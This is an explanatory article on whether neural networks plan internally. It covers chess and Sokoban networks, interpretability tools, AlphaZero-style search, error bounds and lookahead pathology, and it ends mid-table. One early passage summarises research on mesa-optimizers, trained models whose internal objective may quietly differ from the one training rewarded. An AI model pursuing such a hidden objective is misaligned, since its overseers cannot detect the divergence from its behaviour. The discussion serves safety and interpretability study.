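# Neural networks that combine learned heuristics with limited internal look-ahead

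## Heuristics, search and the possibilities between them

A neural network that plays chess takes in a position and outputs a move. A language model takes in text and outputs the next token, a word or a piece of one. Both compute their output using millions or billions of numbers that training has adjusted, and no programmer wrote the procedure those numbers carry out. Researchers describe that procedure in two opposed ways. One is as a large collection of heuristics, which are learned rules that map features of the present situation to a judgement or an action without working out consequences. The other is as a search, in which the network generates several possible courses of action, evaluates them and keeps the best.

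There are many possibilities between heuristics and search. Look-ahead here means any computation that represents future states or actions and uses them to choose the present action. Search is look-ahead that compares alternative lines. A network could also follow one promising line a few moves deep without comparing it with others. Or it could hold rules that together produce a plan, even though each is so local that it doesn't resemble planning.

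### One position, three ways to choose a move

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses a puzzle to illustrate the options. Black's king is in the corner on h8, and White's queen covers g8, the square beside it. White moves a knight to g6, giving check. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, which opens the file in front of the king. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and delivers checkmate. The win takes three moves, counting each player's turn as one, and begins with the sacrifice of a knight.

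A player might find the knight move by recognising a pattern. A commenter on the online version of *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* suggests the rule that knight to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. This crude rule sometimes fails, for example when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 to block the check, or when a black knight on g2 guards h4. Further training adds these exceptions, but no matter how many it adds, the rule still depends only on the current position.

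A program with no chess judgement could reach the same move by brute force. It needs a transition model, which specifies the state that follows from each action, and in chess the rules supply one. The program lists every legal move, then every reply, and so on until each line ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Then it works backwards, assuming each side picks its best option. With roughly thirty legal moves a turn, there are about 27,000 possible lines after three moves and more than 700 million after six, so nobody searches chess to the end.

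Practical methods stop early. They work out a few moves and then hand over to an evaluator, a learned function that estimates how good a state is (the literature also says "value function"). The number of steps before the estimate takes over is the depth of the look-ahead. In symbols, let T(s, a) be the state that follows from action a in state s, and let v(s) be the evaluator's score for the player whose turn it is. The value of s at depth d is then

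V(s, d) = max over a of −V(T(s, a), d − 1), with V(s, 0) = v(s).

The minus sign is there because what is good for the opponent is bad for the player who has just moved. A finished game gets its true score instead of an estimate.

At a depth of two, the search of the puzzle stops after the knight's move and the capture, when White is a knight down and the mate is not yet on the board. An evaluator that mostly counts pieces will give this position a low score, and the program will discard the winning move. An evaluator whose training covered open files and cornered kings will keep it. At a depth of three, the search reaches the checkmate and the estimate no longer matters. Search depth and learned judgement can therefore partly substitute for each other, to an extent that depends on evaluator generality, the range of situations and goals over which the estimates remain accurate.

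A pattern rule, a full tree search and a short look-ahead all yield a policy, which is a function from the current state to an action or to a probability for each action. The term "policy" does not specify how the function is computed. This causes some confusion in chess, where engines have a component called the policy network. Leela Chess Zero (Leela), the engine that Jenner and colleagues study, normally uses that network to propose moves to an outer search. They studied what the network does without the outer search.

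The border between recognising a pattern and looking ahead is also less sharp than the puzzle suggests. In a reply to the commenter, one co-author of the paper describes a continuum. A network could learn the knight trick only for those exact squares, or in a form that also covers the mirror image, with the king on a8. It could learn that the pawn is in effect pinned, so that other pieces can also capture on g6, and so on up to something like a general algorithm. The commenter answers that look-ahead can be detected in combinations absent from training. If no training game had a bishop dropping back to spoil the mate, a network using a pattern rule would miss the block, while one that worked through the moves would find it. This seems the better test, though generalisation also comes in degrees, and the two did not reach agreement.

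### How many steps a network has

A network's architecture limits how much look-ahead it could do. A feedforward network passes its input through a fixed stack of layers, each working on the previous layer's output. One run through the stack is called a forward pass. A layer can do many calculations in parallel, but a calculation that needs the result of another must wait for a later layer. Leela's network has 15 layers, whether the position contains a mate in one or a mate in eight. The rook can give check on h4 only after the pawn has left the h-file, which requires the knight on g6, so a network that computed these steps in order would use up layers at each one.

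A recurrent network applies the same weights repeatedly to a stored hidden state, so its number of layers does not limit how many sequential steps it can compute. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, study one that plays a box-pushing puzzle. Its three layers run three times for each action, which makes nine layers of sequential computation. The hidden state then carries over to the next action, so the network can continue unfinished computation.

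Transformers, the usual kind of language model, are hard to classify as either heuristics or search. Each forward pass has a fixed number of layers, but it produces only one token. As Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain in *PatchLens*, longer output requires appending that token to the input and running the model again. A model that writes out its reasoning therefore gets more serial steps than one that must answer at once.

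### Where the question came from, and the mixed answer

Much of the interest in these networks comes from AI safety, particularly from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer. The definition concerns internal structure, not behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the searching. Mesa-optimizers are a safety concern because their objective may differ from the one that training rewarded. For example, an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red might be searching for doors or for red things, and observers could not tell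 which from its behaviour until it came to a maze with a blue door.

Hubinger and colleagues also offer a toy model of when training should produce search. An environment has N kinds of task, each needing its own policy. Training has a total optimization power P, measured in bits, where one bit halves the space of options. Giving the network the ability to do x bits of search at run time costs f(x) of that total. The remainder tunes heuristics and has to spread over all N tasks, while the run-time search applies in full to whichever task turns up. Each task therefore receives

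(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Tuning heuristics is the better use of training when there are few tasks, and adding run-time search is better when there are many. The best amount of search, x, satisfies f′(x) = N, where N is the number of tasks and f(x) is the training effort, in bits, needed to add x bits of search. Training should therefore add search until one more bit takes N bits of training effort. If each further bit takes more effort than the last, the best choice will often be a mix of heuristics and search.

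The formula leaves out the computation that search requires. The 2022 essay *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* argues that, because of this requirement, training should usually produce heuristics rather than search. Modern training tunes a massively parallel computation with perhaps 50 serial steps and a fixed memory, and any capacity used to evaluate candidates is unavailable for improving a direct policy. The essay allows an exception for domains such as randomised mazes, which have few regularities for a heuristic to exploit.

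Hobbhahn and Peigné (2023), in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, also start from the limited budget, but they expect "a messy stack of heuristics" with some search-like abilities, less tidy than the tree searches that programmers write. They compare this to a chess grandmaster with one second per move, which is too little time to work through a tree. The grandmaster relies on habits from years of play, many of them formed by slow calculation, so the quick choice approximates the result of a search without carrying one out. Given more time, strong players do calculate, but they skip branches that experience rules out and jump over sequences they already know.

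Hobbhahn and Peigné argue mostly from architecture. A feedforward network cannot call the same module twice, so to repeat an algorithm it would need copies of it in successive layers. A network that used its n layers for n steps of tree search would probably play worse than one that filled them with heuristics. They predict that networks trained on small optimization problems, such as packing the most valuable items under a weight limit, will not rediscover the textbook solutions, and they expect the same for mazes and chess. They concede that they would have to rethink all of this for architectures with more recurrence.

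Networks that combine learned heuristics with limited look-ahead could be of two rather different kinds. In the first, heuristics guide a short look-ahead by picking out the few moves worth considering. The network represents the states that follow, and an evaluator scores the last of them. A commenter on *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* expects training to produce this kind of network, with a great many heuristics about what usually works and a much more efficient search that uses them.

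In the second machine, local rules combine into something that works like search, though no component generates or scores candidate plans. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, describe a Sokoban network of roughly this sort. Small filters extend a route through its hidden state, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. At an obstacle the activation turns negative, and the same filters carry the negative value back along the route, which erases the last few steps and lets another route form. Each filter resembles a heuristic because it only maps activations on nearby squares to a new activation, but the filters also encode how each action changes position, which is part of a transition model. A researcher who looked only for a list of scored candidate plans could miss this mechanism.

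### Reading and changing what happens inside

Researchers cannot tell from a network's moves alone whether it uses a pattern-matching rule or a shallow search, because a good enough rule chooses the same moves as the search. They therefore examine the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a piece of information from a network's activations. For Leela, this might be the square White will move to next. Experimenters often train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights, to check that the probe isn't computing the information itself. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it.

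Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it as overwriting some activations during one run with stored activations from a run on a different input, then observing the effect on the output. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. If copying an activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run changes the answer to Paris, that activation was sufficient to produce the difference. Jenner and colleagues use patching to test whether an activation is necessary. They alter one detail of a chess position so that the best move changes, then copy an activation from the altered run into the original run. If the network no longer finds the right move, the overwritten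 activation held information it needed.

Patching shows that an activation matters for a particular contrast between inputs, but patching one place at a time reveals little about how places interact. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) quantify this gap in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* for an idealised case with linear connections, allowing explanations that are polynomials of degree three or less. Single patches leave 30% of the dimensions of this space of explanations undetermined with two components, and 71.4% with five. The problem may be smaller in real networks. In a well-studied circuit of the language model GPT-2 small, changing an upstream component altered a downstream component's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size, though Kadu and colleagues treat this result as exploratory.

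Ablation means removing a component or replacing its value to measure what it contributes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes replacing the value with zero, an average, a random value or the value from another input. A large drop in performance shows that the network was relying on the component, but the component may have been in use even if the drop is small, because other parts may take over its job. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) names this backup behaviour as a difficulty for automated methods of tracing which components do what.

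The logit lens applies mostly to language models. A transformer converts its last layer's activations into scores for every token in its vocabulary, and the logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers to get a provisional answer at each. It can show when a candidate word first appears, but a word that ranks first at layer 10 may drop out later, and information the model depends on may never appear as a top-ranked word. The method works poorly on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that for the language models BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top-ranked token was often just the input token in more than half the layers.

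### Four questions for any network

With these tools a researcher can place a network between the extremes by asking four things.

1. What does the network represent about the future? It could be whole states, a list of actions, or only the square where a piece will land. Activations that encode future actions or outputs and causally affect what the network does are a plan representation. In their 2024 paper Taufeeque and colleagues set two conditions for one: a simple probe can read the plan, and editing the activations changes the plan to match.
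2. How deep does it reach? The answer can differ from input to input within one network. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* reports that Leela processes information up to seven moves ahead, but that this varies greatly with the position.
3. Does the network compare alternatives? Jenner and colleagues tested only single lines of play, and for that reason they write of look-ahead and avoid the word search.
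4. Does the result decide the output? A network might compute a correct continuation and still play something else. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines chess puzzles in which learned preferences override the look-ahead.

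## How game engines combine a learned evaluator with limited search

A game engine is the easiest place to study learned judgement combined with look-ahead, because programmers built the evaluator and the search separately. They can replace the evaluator, limit the search to one move or switch the search off, and measure the effect on play.

### Searching to a fixed depth

The simplest engine runs the depth-limited search from the previous section. It looks h moves ahead, scores the leaves of the search tree (the positions where the lines end) and plays the first move of the best line.

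Suppose h is 2 and White can move a rook or a bishop. Black has two replies to each. After the rook move the leaves score 0 and +1 for White, and after the bishop move they score −1 and +3. Black will choose the reply that is worse for White, so the rook move is worth 0 and the bishop move −1. White therefore moves the rook, even though the highest-scoring leaf follows the bishop move. Once Black has replied, the engine starts a new search from the new position, so it commits to only one move of its plan at a time.

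The engine could have skipped the +3 leaf once it found the reply that scores −1, because that reply already makes the bishop move worse than the rook move. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, gives the same answer as the full search while evaluating fewer positions.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, combined an evaluator with limited search. The evaluator was a weighted sum of expert-designed features, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. It was reliable only in quiet positions, with no captures or checks pending, so Stockfish followed captures until the position settled, rather than stopping at a fixed depth, and then applied the evaluator. Other programmers kept the alpha-beta search but used a learned evaluator. One such engine,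 Giraffe, trained its neural network through self-play and reached a standard comparable to that of international masters.

### How AlphaZero searches

AlphaZero, introduced by Silver and colleagues, uses a single network as both policy and evaluator. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. AlphaZero searches using Monte Carlo tree search, which grows the tree unevenly, one position at a time. Each addition is a simulation with four steps.

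1. Selection. Starting from the current position, the program moves down the tree, choosing a move at each position by a formula given below, until it reaches a move it has not tried.
2. Expansion. It uses the rules to work out the position after that move and adds it to the tree.
3. Evaluation. The network gives the new position a value and a probability for each move available there. If the game is over, the true result replaces the estimate.
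4. Backup. The program goes back up the path, adds one to the visit count of every move on it, and includes the new value in each move's average.

After a set number of simulations (800 per move in AlphaZero's training), the program chooses a move based on how often the search visited each one. In competition, it plays the most visited move. Visit count is a safer guide than average evaluation because one bad estimate can distort an average over only two visits.

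The selection formula has the name PUCT. At position s the program picks the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the average value of the simulations that went through move a, here on a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. P(s, a), called the prior, is the probability that the network's policy gave the move. N(s, a) is the number of visits to the move, and N(s) is the total over all moves at s. The number c weights the second term, a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), c starts at 1.25 and rises very slowly with the number of visits.

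The knight sacrifice from the chess puzzle in the previous section can serve as an example, with invented numbers. After 100 simulations, with c at 1.25, the position might look like this:

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen move | 0.6 | 80 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| Rook move | 0.3 | 18 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Knight sacrifice | 0.1 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.82 |

The knight move has the lowest prior and the lowest average, but the program selects it because it has only two visits. If the simulation reaches a position that the evaluator scores at 0.9, the knight's average rises to 0.57 and its total to 0.88, so the next simulation tries the knight move again. If the evaluator scores the position at 0.1 instead, the total drops to 0.61 and the next simulation tries the rook move. A low prior therefore delays a good move but does not rule it out, as long as the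 evaluator gives high scores to the positions the move leads to.

AlphaZero's Monte Carlo tree search explores promising lines more deeply than poor ones. It also averages the values of the positions it evaluates below a move, whereas alpha-beta search passes back the value of one leaf. Silver and colleagues argue that a neural evaluator makes occasional large errors, which tend to cancel in an average but which alpha-beta can pass up to the root. They did not test this explanation separately, but AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish while searching 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

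### How the network absorbs the search

The visit counts also train the network. For each position in a game that AlphaZero plays against itself, the program records the share of visits that each move received, π(a) = N(s, a) / N(s), and the game's eventual result z. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

where v is the network's predicted result, p(a) is the probability it gave to move a, and the sum runs over the moves. (A further small term discourages large weights.) The squared term pulls the evaluator towards actual results. The sum is smallest when the policy's probabilities match the visit shares.

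If 600 of 800 simulations go through the knight sacrifice, the policy's training target for that move is 0.75, compared with its initial estimate of 0.1. After enough such examples, the network gives the sacrifice a high probability before any search, and the search can use its simulations to examine the moves that follow. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which search improves the training targets and training improves later searches. AlphaZero trained this way on 44 million games of chess.

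AlphaZero needs the rules of the game to compute each new position. Its successor, MuZero (Schrittwieser et al.), learns a transition model instead. One part of MuZero's network turns the board or screen into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. Another takes a hidden state and an action and produces the next hidden state and the expected reward. A third predicts a policy and a value from any hidden state. Training unrolls the model for five steps and improves only its predictions of rewards, policies and values, so the hidden states need not contain enough information to reconstruct the board. MuZero nevertheless matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go.

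Schrittwieser and colleagues also ran the trained MuZero on Atari video games with a single simulation per move, which amounts to playing from the policy alone. It still performed well, and they suggest that the policy had internalised the benefits of search during training.

### What extra depth guarantees

Searching deeper has a mathematical guarantee, at least for a single agent that collects rewards and has an exact transition model. Let γ (gamma) be the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each step the agent waits. Let V*(s) be the highest total discounted reward the agent could collect from state s. Suppose the evaluator's estimate of V* is wrong by at most e in every state.

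One step of look-ahead, called a backup, replaces the estimate for a state with the highest available sum of the immediate reward and γ times the estimate for the next state. The reward is exact, so the only error comes from the next state's estimate. Multiplying by γ shrinks that error, and taking the maximum cannot enlarge it. If the original estimates are off by at most e, the error is at most γe after one backup and γ^(h−1)·e after h − 1 backups. *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) points out that acting on h steps of look-ahead is the same as acting on one step with an evaluator that has already had h − 1 backups.

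It remains to find the cost of acting on one step of look-ahead when the estimates are off by at most δ. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the proof, which goes back to Singh and Yee in 1994. The agent picks a wrong action only if that action looks at least as good as the best one. At worst, the evaluator overrates the state after the wrong action by δ and underrates the state after the best action by δ. Both states are one step away, so the mistake costs at most 2γδ. The agent may go on to make similar mistakes from the next state. If L is the largest total loss from any state, then L ≤ 2γδ + γL, which gives L ≤ 2γδ/(1 − γ). Putting γ^(h−1)·e in place of δ gives the bound for h steps:

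loss ≤ 2γ^h·e / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and e = 1, the loss is at most 18 at depth 1, 11.8 at depth 5 and 2.4 at depth 20.

This limits the worst case, and it does not promise that each extra step helps. An evaluator may happen to rank the states one step away correctly and misjudge those two steps away. The agent with the shallower look-ahead then makes the better choice, and both agents stay within their bounds. (A later section is about such cases.)

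The bound is also weak at the discount factors that engines use. MuZero used 0.997 for Atari games, which for e = 1 gives a bound of about 665 at a depth of 1 and still about 628 at a depth of 20. For board games it used 1, which makes the denominator zero, so the formula gives no bound. The evidence that search helps at chess and Go comes from experiments.

A learned transition model introduces its own errors. The corresponding bound in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) still multiplies the evaluator's error by γ^h, but adds a term for the model's errors, which accumulate over the imagined steps.

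### How much depth agents need

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) remains the most thorough attempt to separate the effects of MuZero's different uses of search. It covers eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, Sokoban and Go on a 9×9 board. Scores are scaled so that an untrained network gets 0% and the full system gets 100%. A version that looked only one step ahead in training, and used no search when tested, reached a median of 46.7%. Full search during training raised the median to 90.3%, although the agent still chose its actions in tests from the policy alone. Adding search at decision time accounted for the remaining improvement, and it helped most in Go and in Acrobot, the task of swinging up a jointed pendulum.

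They then limited the depth of the tree during training. Two steps were enough for reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go, though deeper trees did better in both. These agents also played without search when tested, so the experiment measures how deep a search must be to train a good policy, rather than to choose a good move with a given policy.

*Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that AlphaZero plays much better with search than its trained network does alone, and treats training as secondary to what happens at decision time. Much of the disagreement about the importance of search comes from the choice of tasks. The paper bases its argument on AlphaZero and the backgammon program TD-Gammon, and games like these seem to reward calculation. When Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero more time per move, it kept improving at Go up to searches about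 a hundred times longer than those in its training. In Atari games, the gains were small and levelled off at around 100 simulations.

More search helps less if the evaluator is wrong about the states the search reaches. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which expands all moves equally and ignores the policy. Performance collapsed, even with a perfect simulator. In Sokoban, an agent that tried every available action and took the one with the highest estimated value did much worse than the policy with no search. Their explanation is that the evaluator had learned mostly from states the policy leads to, so its estimates were poor after actions the policy rarely takes. The policy in AlphaZero and MuZero therefore saves time and also keeps the search among positions the evaluator can score accurately.

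Another remedy is to train the evaluator on the states that a search visits. *Beyond Single-Step Updates* (Hadar, Agostinelli and Shperberg, 2026) did this for Rubik's Cube, a sliding puzzle with 35 tiles, and Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a switch also flips the adjacent ones. The evaluator estimates the number of moves left to the solution. The usual training method takes a random state and sets its target to one move plus the lowest estimate among the states one move away. This paper instead ran a short search of 10, 50 or 100 expansions from the state. For each state at the edge of the explored region, it added the path length to the evaluator's estimate, and it used the lowest sum as the target.

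One-step training, the usual method, left areas where the evaluator badly underestimated the distance to the solution. In one sliding-puzzle position, most tiles were in place but many moves remained. The one-step evaluator estimated about 3 moves, while evaluators trained with search estimated 15 or 16. In Lights Out, the one-step evaluator solved at most 13.2% of the test puzzles, far fewer than the best search-trained evaluators.

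Deeper targets were only part of the cause. Hadar and colleagues also trained evaluators on the states from the short searches while keeping the one-step targets. For Rubik's Cube, these evaluators ended up guiding the final search more efficiently than those with deeper targets. The wider range of training states therefore helped more than the longer look-ahead, at least in that puzzle. Hadar and colleagues also warn that very long training searches may introduce errors.

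Other recent work lets the agent decide how much to search. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, trained a small network to set the number of simulations for an AlphaZero-style planner in games that continue while the planner works. In Tetris, the planner scored 45.6 with this network and 27.6 with the best fixed number of simulations. The network chose the shortest search on nearly empty boards and longer ones on crowded boards, where a badly placed piece does more harm. Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, trained a similar controller that uses a measure of a fast policy's uncertainty to choose between that policy and planners of several depths. As the policy learned from the planner's solutions, the controller called the planner less and eventually used only the policy.

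### From an engine to a single network

A single network could divide the work among its layers as an engine divides it between its evaluator and its search. If it does, then, as in engines, a short look-ahead would be enough where the estimates are good, but it would go wrong in positions unlike those in training.

A network does not need a separate evaluator, transition model and search tree. MuZero's hidden states already mix whatever information helps to predict rewards, policies and values, but programmers still wrote the tree search and the PUCT formula. In *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) instead used a network that applies one block of weights several times before it outputs an action, with no separate model, tree or PUCT formula. On most tasks, performance improved with more repetitions, often up to about five. After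 training only on nearby goals, the network also reached distant ones more often than feedforward networks with up to five times as many parameters.

Extra repetitions can thus help a network in some of the ways that extra simulations help an engine. The repetitions may represent future states or refine a judgement of the present one. The error bound does not apply to such a network, because it has no setting for h and no separate evaluator with a measurable error e.

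Training the policy network on visit counts does not favour internal look-ahead over pattern recognition. A pattern rule and an internal look-ahead that give the knight sacrifice the same probability match the visit shares equally well.

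## When looking further ahead makes choices worse

Despite the h-step error bound, a program that looks further ahead can choose worse moves. Researchers have studied two such failures since the early decades of computer chess. In the horizon effect, a program makes moves that push an unavoidable loss past the depth of its search. In lookahead pathology, decisions get worse as the search gets deeper.

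### The horizon effect

Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, traced the horizon effect to an interaction between the evaluator and the rule for ending the search. A loss beyond the depth limit does not affect the score, so a move that delays a loss past the limit raises the score, even though the loss still comes and the delay may worsen the position.

In *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, Friedel (2020) retells an example from Berliner's doctoral thesis. Black's pawns are about to win White's bishop on a4. If the bishop retreats to b3, Black traps it by advancing a pawn to c4. The program searches three moves ahead and then follows any captures, which is enough to find that the retreat fails.

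The program then tries advancing its e-pawn to e5, where it attacks a knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight and material stays level. If Black takes the pawn, White retreats the bishop to b3, which uses up the three moves. Black can still trap the bishop by moving a pawn to c4, but the program never examines this move because it isn't a capture. It scores the position as one pawn lost and the bishop saved, and it plays e5.

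After Black takes the pawn, the bishop is in the same trouble as before. The program now gives up a rook for a less valuable piece on d7, because Black has to recapture, which again pushes the loss of the bishop beyond the program's search depth. In another of Friedel's examples, Black can win easily by letting White's bishop take a rook. Many programs of the time instead put four pawns in the bishop's path, one after another, and lost them all, which left the game a draw.

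The usual remedy, called quiescence search, is to keep searching until the position is quiet, as Stockfish did. This prevents the crudest mistakes, such as stopping just after White's bishop has taken a defended pawn and counting White a pawn ahead. But the program in the first example already used quiescence search. It failed because its definition of "quiet" covered only captures, and the threat was a pawn move that trapped a piece. A fuller remedy would also follow serious threats, which takes more time. Searching two moves deeper would also show that the pawn sacrifice only delays the loss, but the program could then sacrifice the rook to delay it by another two moves.

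### A game in which search adds errors

The horizon effect can occur at any fixed depth, but a deep enough search fixes each instance of it. In lookahead pathology, by contrast, deeper search consistently leads to worse decisions. Dana Nau and Donald Beal independently found games where this happens in the early 1980s. A small example, worked out by hand, shows how it can happen.

Every position in the game offers two moves and is either won or lost for the player to move. A position is lost only if both moves lead to positions won for the opponent. If the share of won positions, p, is the same at every level, then p² = 1 − p, which gives p = 0.618. The evaluator labels each leaf as won or lost, and each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong.

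One level above the leaves, a lost position has two won children, and the search labels it correctly only if both of their labels are right. The search therefore mislabels it with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

A won position has at least one lost child. In 76.4% of cases it has exactly one, and the search makes a mistake if the lost child's label is wrong and the won child's label is right, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. In the other 23.6% both children are lost, and both labels must be wrong, which has probability 0.01. The average error for won positions is 0.764 × 0.09 + 0.236 × 0.01 = 0.0711. Over all positions, the error is

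0.618 × 0.0711 + 0.382 × 0.19 = 0.117.

One level of search raises the overall error from 0.10 to 0.117, and a second level raises it to 0.141. The calculation for the second level replaces the original 0.10 with separate errors of 0.0711 for won children and 0.19 for lost children. This gives an error of 1 − (1 − 0.0711)² = 0.137 for a lost position and 0.764 × 0.19 × 0.9289 + 0.236 × 0.19² = 0.143 for a won position.

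The calculation changes if the two children of any position always have the same true value and everything else stays the same, including the independence of the evaluator's errors. A position is then lost exactly when its children are won, so half of all positions are won. One level up, the error is still 0.19 for lost positions, but it is only 0.1² = 0.01 for won positions, because both labels must be wrong. The average is 0.10, the same as at the leaves. At the next level, the error is 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199 for lost positions and 0.19² = 0.0361 for won positions, so the average falls to 0.028.

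Continuing for two more levels gives these average errors:

| Levels above the leaves | Independent siblings | Identical siblings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.117 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.141 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.160 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 0.193 | 0.003 |

The error for identical siblings rises slightly at the third level, but it falls sharply over every two levels.

Choosing a good move is different from scoring positions accurately. Suppose one move wins and the other loses, and the program picks the move with the better label, or either at random if the labels are equal. Its chance of choosing correctly is 1 minus the average of the two moves' error rates. With independent siblings below these moves, searches of depth 1, 2 and 3 choose correctly 90%, 87% and 86% of the time. With identical siblings, the figures are 90%, 90% and 97%.

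Deeper search can sometimes improve choices even when it makes scores less accurate. *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) describes a study of chess endgames with a king and rook against a king, where this could happen because the search biased all the scores in a similar way and so preserved their order.

### Branching, similarity and granularity

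Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, examined which combinations of factors matter most for pathology. They found that pathology is more likely and more severe when the branching factor (the number of moves per position) is higher, nearby positions are less similar, and the evaluator is coarser. The small game helps explain the effects of all three factors.

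More branching gives the search more chances to misjudge a lost position. With a leaf error of 0.10, the chance of at least one wrong child label is 19% with two moves and 65% with ten. Lost positions become rarer as branching increases, but not enough to offset this. Beal (1999) calculated in *The Nature of Minimax Search* that when errors are rare, each level of search multiplies the error by 1.24 with two moves per position and by 2.82 with forty.

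A won position is less likely to be misjudged when sibling positions tend to have the same value. If only one of two moves wins, the player depends on that move's label being correct, but if both win, one correct label is enough. Beal extended his calculation to games in which some fraction of sibling groups contain only positions of equal value. With 16 moves per position, search reduces errors once that fraction is above about 0.3. He then checked endgames with a king and pawn against a king and found a fraction of 0.7 to 0.8. Sibling positions in real games often have the same value because a single move usually changes only a small part of the board.

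The third factor, granularity, is the number of different scores the evaluator can give. If the only scores are "won" and "lost", and siblings are independent, the winning and losing moves in the small game receive the same label 18% of the time at depth 1 and 24% at depth 3, and the program has to guess between them. An evaluator with many possible scores rarely produces a tie, and even a slight difference between two positions can indicate the better one.

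Other features of real games also protect them from this pathology. In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, Abramson (2013) ran a game-playing program with two evaluators. Deeper search made play worse with the evaluator that recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not with the one that recognised them at various levels. Chess is like the second case, since checkmate can happen early and can be identified without an estimate.

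Even so, pathology also occurs outside artificial games. Zuckerman and colleagues report that Nau and colleagues found it in 5.5% to 9.2% of positions in chess endgame databases, although deeper search was better overall. In the African board game Kalah, it occurred throughout the game when there were enough moves per position.

Zuckerman and colleagues also argue that every interesting game has some pathological positions. In their two-move analysis, search increases the error only at positions where every move loses, and the same player would always win a game without such positions. They propose tracking the likely error alongside each score and using the direct evaluation of a position wherever search would be less reliable. They tested this method on a game by Judea Pearl, in which players take turns splitting a grid of ones and zeros until one square remains. With random squares and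 a 20% evaluator error, the modified search made over 20% more correct decisions than ordinary search at depth 7. The method's weakness is that it assumes errors are independent, when an evaluator that is wrong about one position will often be wrong about the positions that follow from it.

### Pathology in Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero's search averages many evaluations, which Silver and colleagues credit with cancelling out large errors. Averaging can also hide the difference between a winning and a losing move. Nguyen and Ramanujan built a family of games to test for this effect in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022).

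Each game is generated from the top down, and every position is given a true value, a win for one player or the other. If the player to move has already lost, every child position is also a loss for that player. If the player to move can win, one randomly chosen child keeps the win, and each of the others becomes a loss for that player with probability γ, called the critical rate. (This γ is unrelated to the discount factor.) At γ = 0 no move is ever a mistake, while at γ = 1 the player to move has only one winning move in each won position.

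To see whether such games resemble chess, the researchers used deep Stockfish searches to estimate the critical rate of real chess positions. The rate was above 0.9 in 40% to 50% of the sampled positions. Their evaluator also uses chess data, drawing each score at random from those Stockfish gave to won or lost positions without searching.

The search was UCT, the most common form of Monte Carlo tree search. It has no policy network, and at position s it selects the move a with the highest value of

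Q(s, a) + c · √(log N(s) / N(s, a)),

where Q and N mean the same as in AlphaZero's formula and a higher c means more exploration. For each setting, Nguyen and Ramanujan ran searches of 10 to 100,000 simulations on 500 games. At γ = 1, more simulations eventually led to worse decisions whatever the exploration constant, branching factor or evaluator. At γ = 0.9, this happened mainly with many moves per position and a high c. At γ = 0.5, it almost never happened.

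They also proved that a perfect evaluator does not prevent the problem. If γ = 1 and c is large enough, UCT expands the tree almost evenly, and its averages reflect the share of won positions below each move. With two moves per position, the shares of wins for the player choosing at the root, counted at the levels where it is that player's turn, are as follows:

| Depth | Below the winning move | Below the losing move |
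|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 62.5% |
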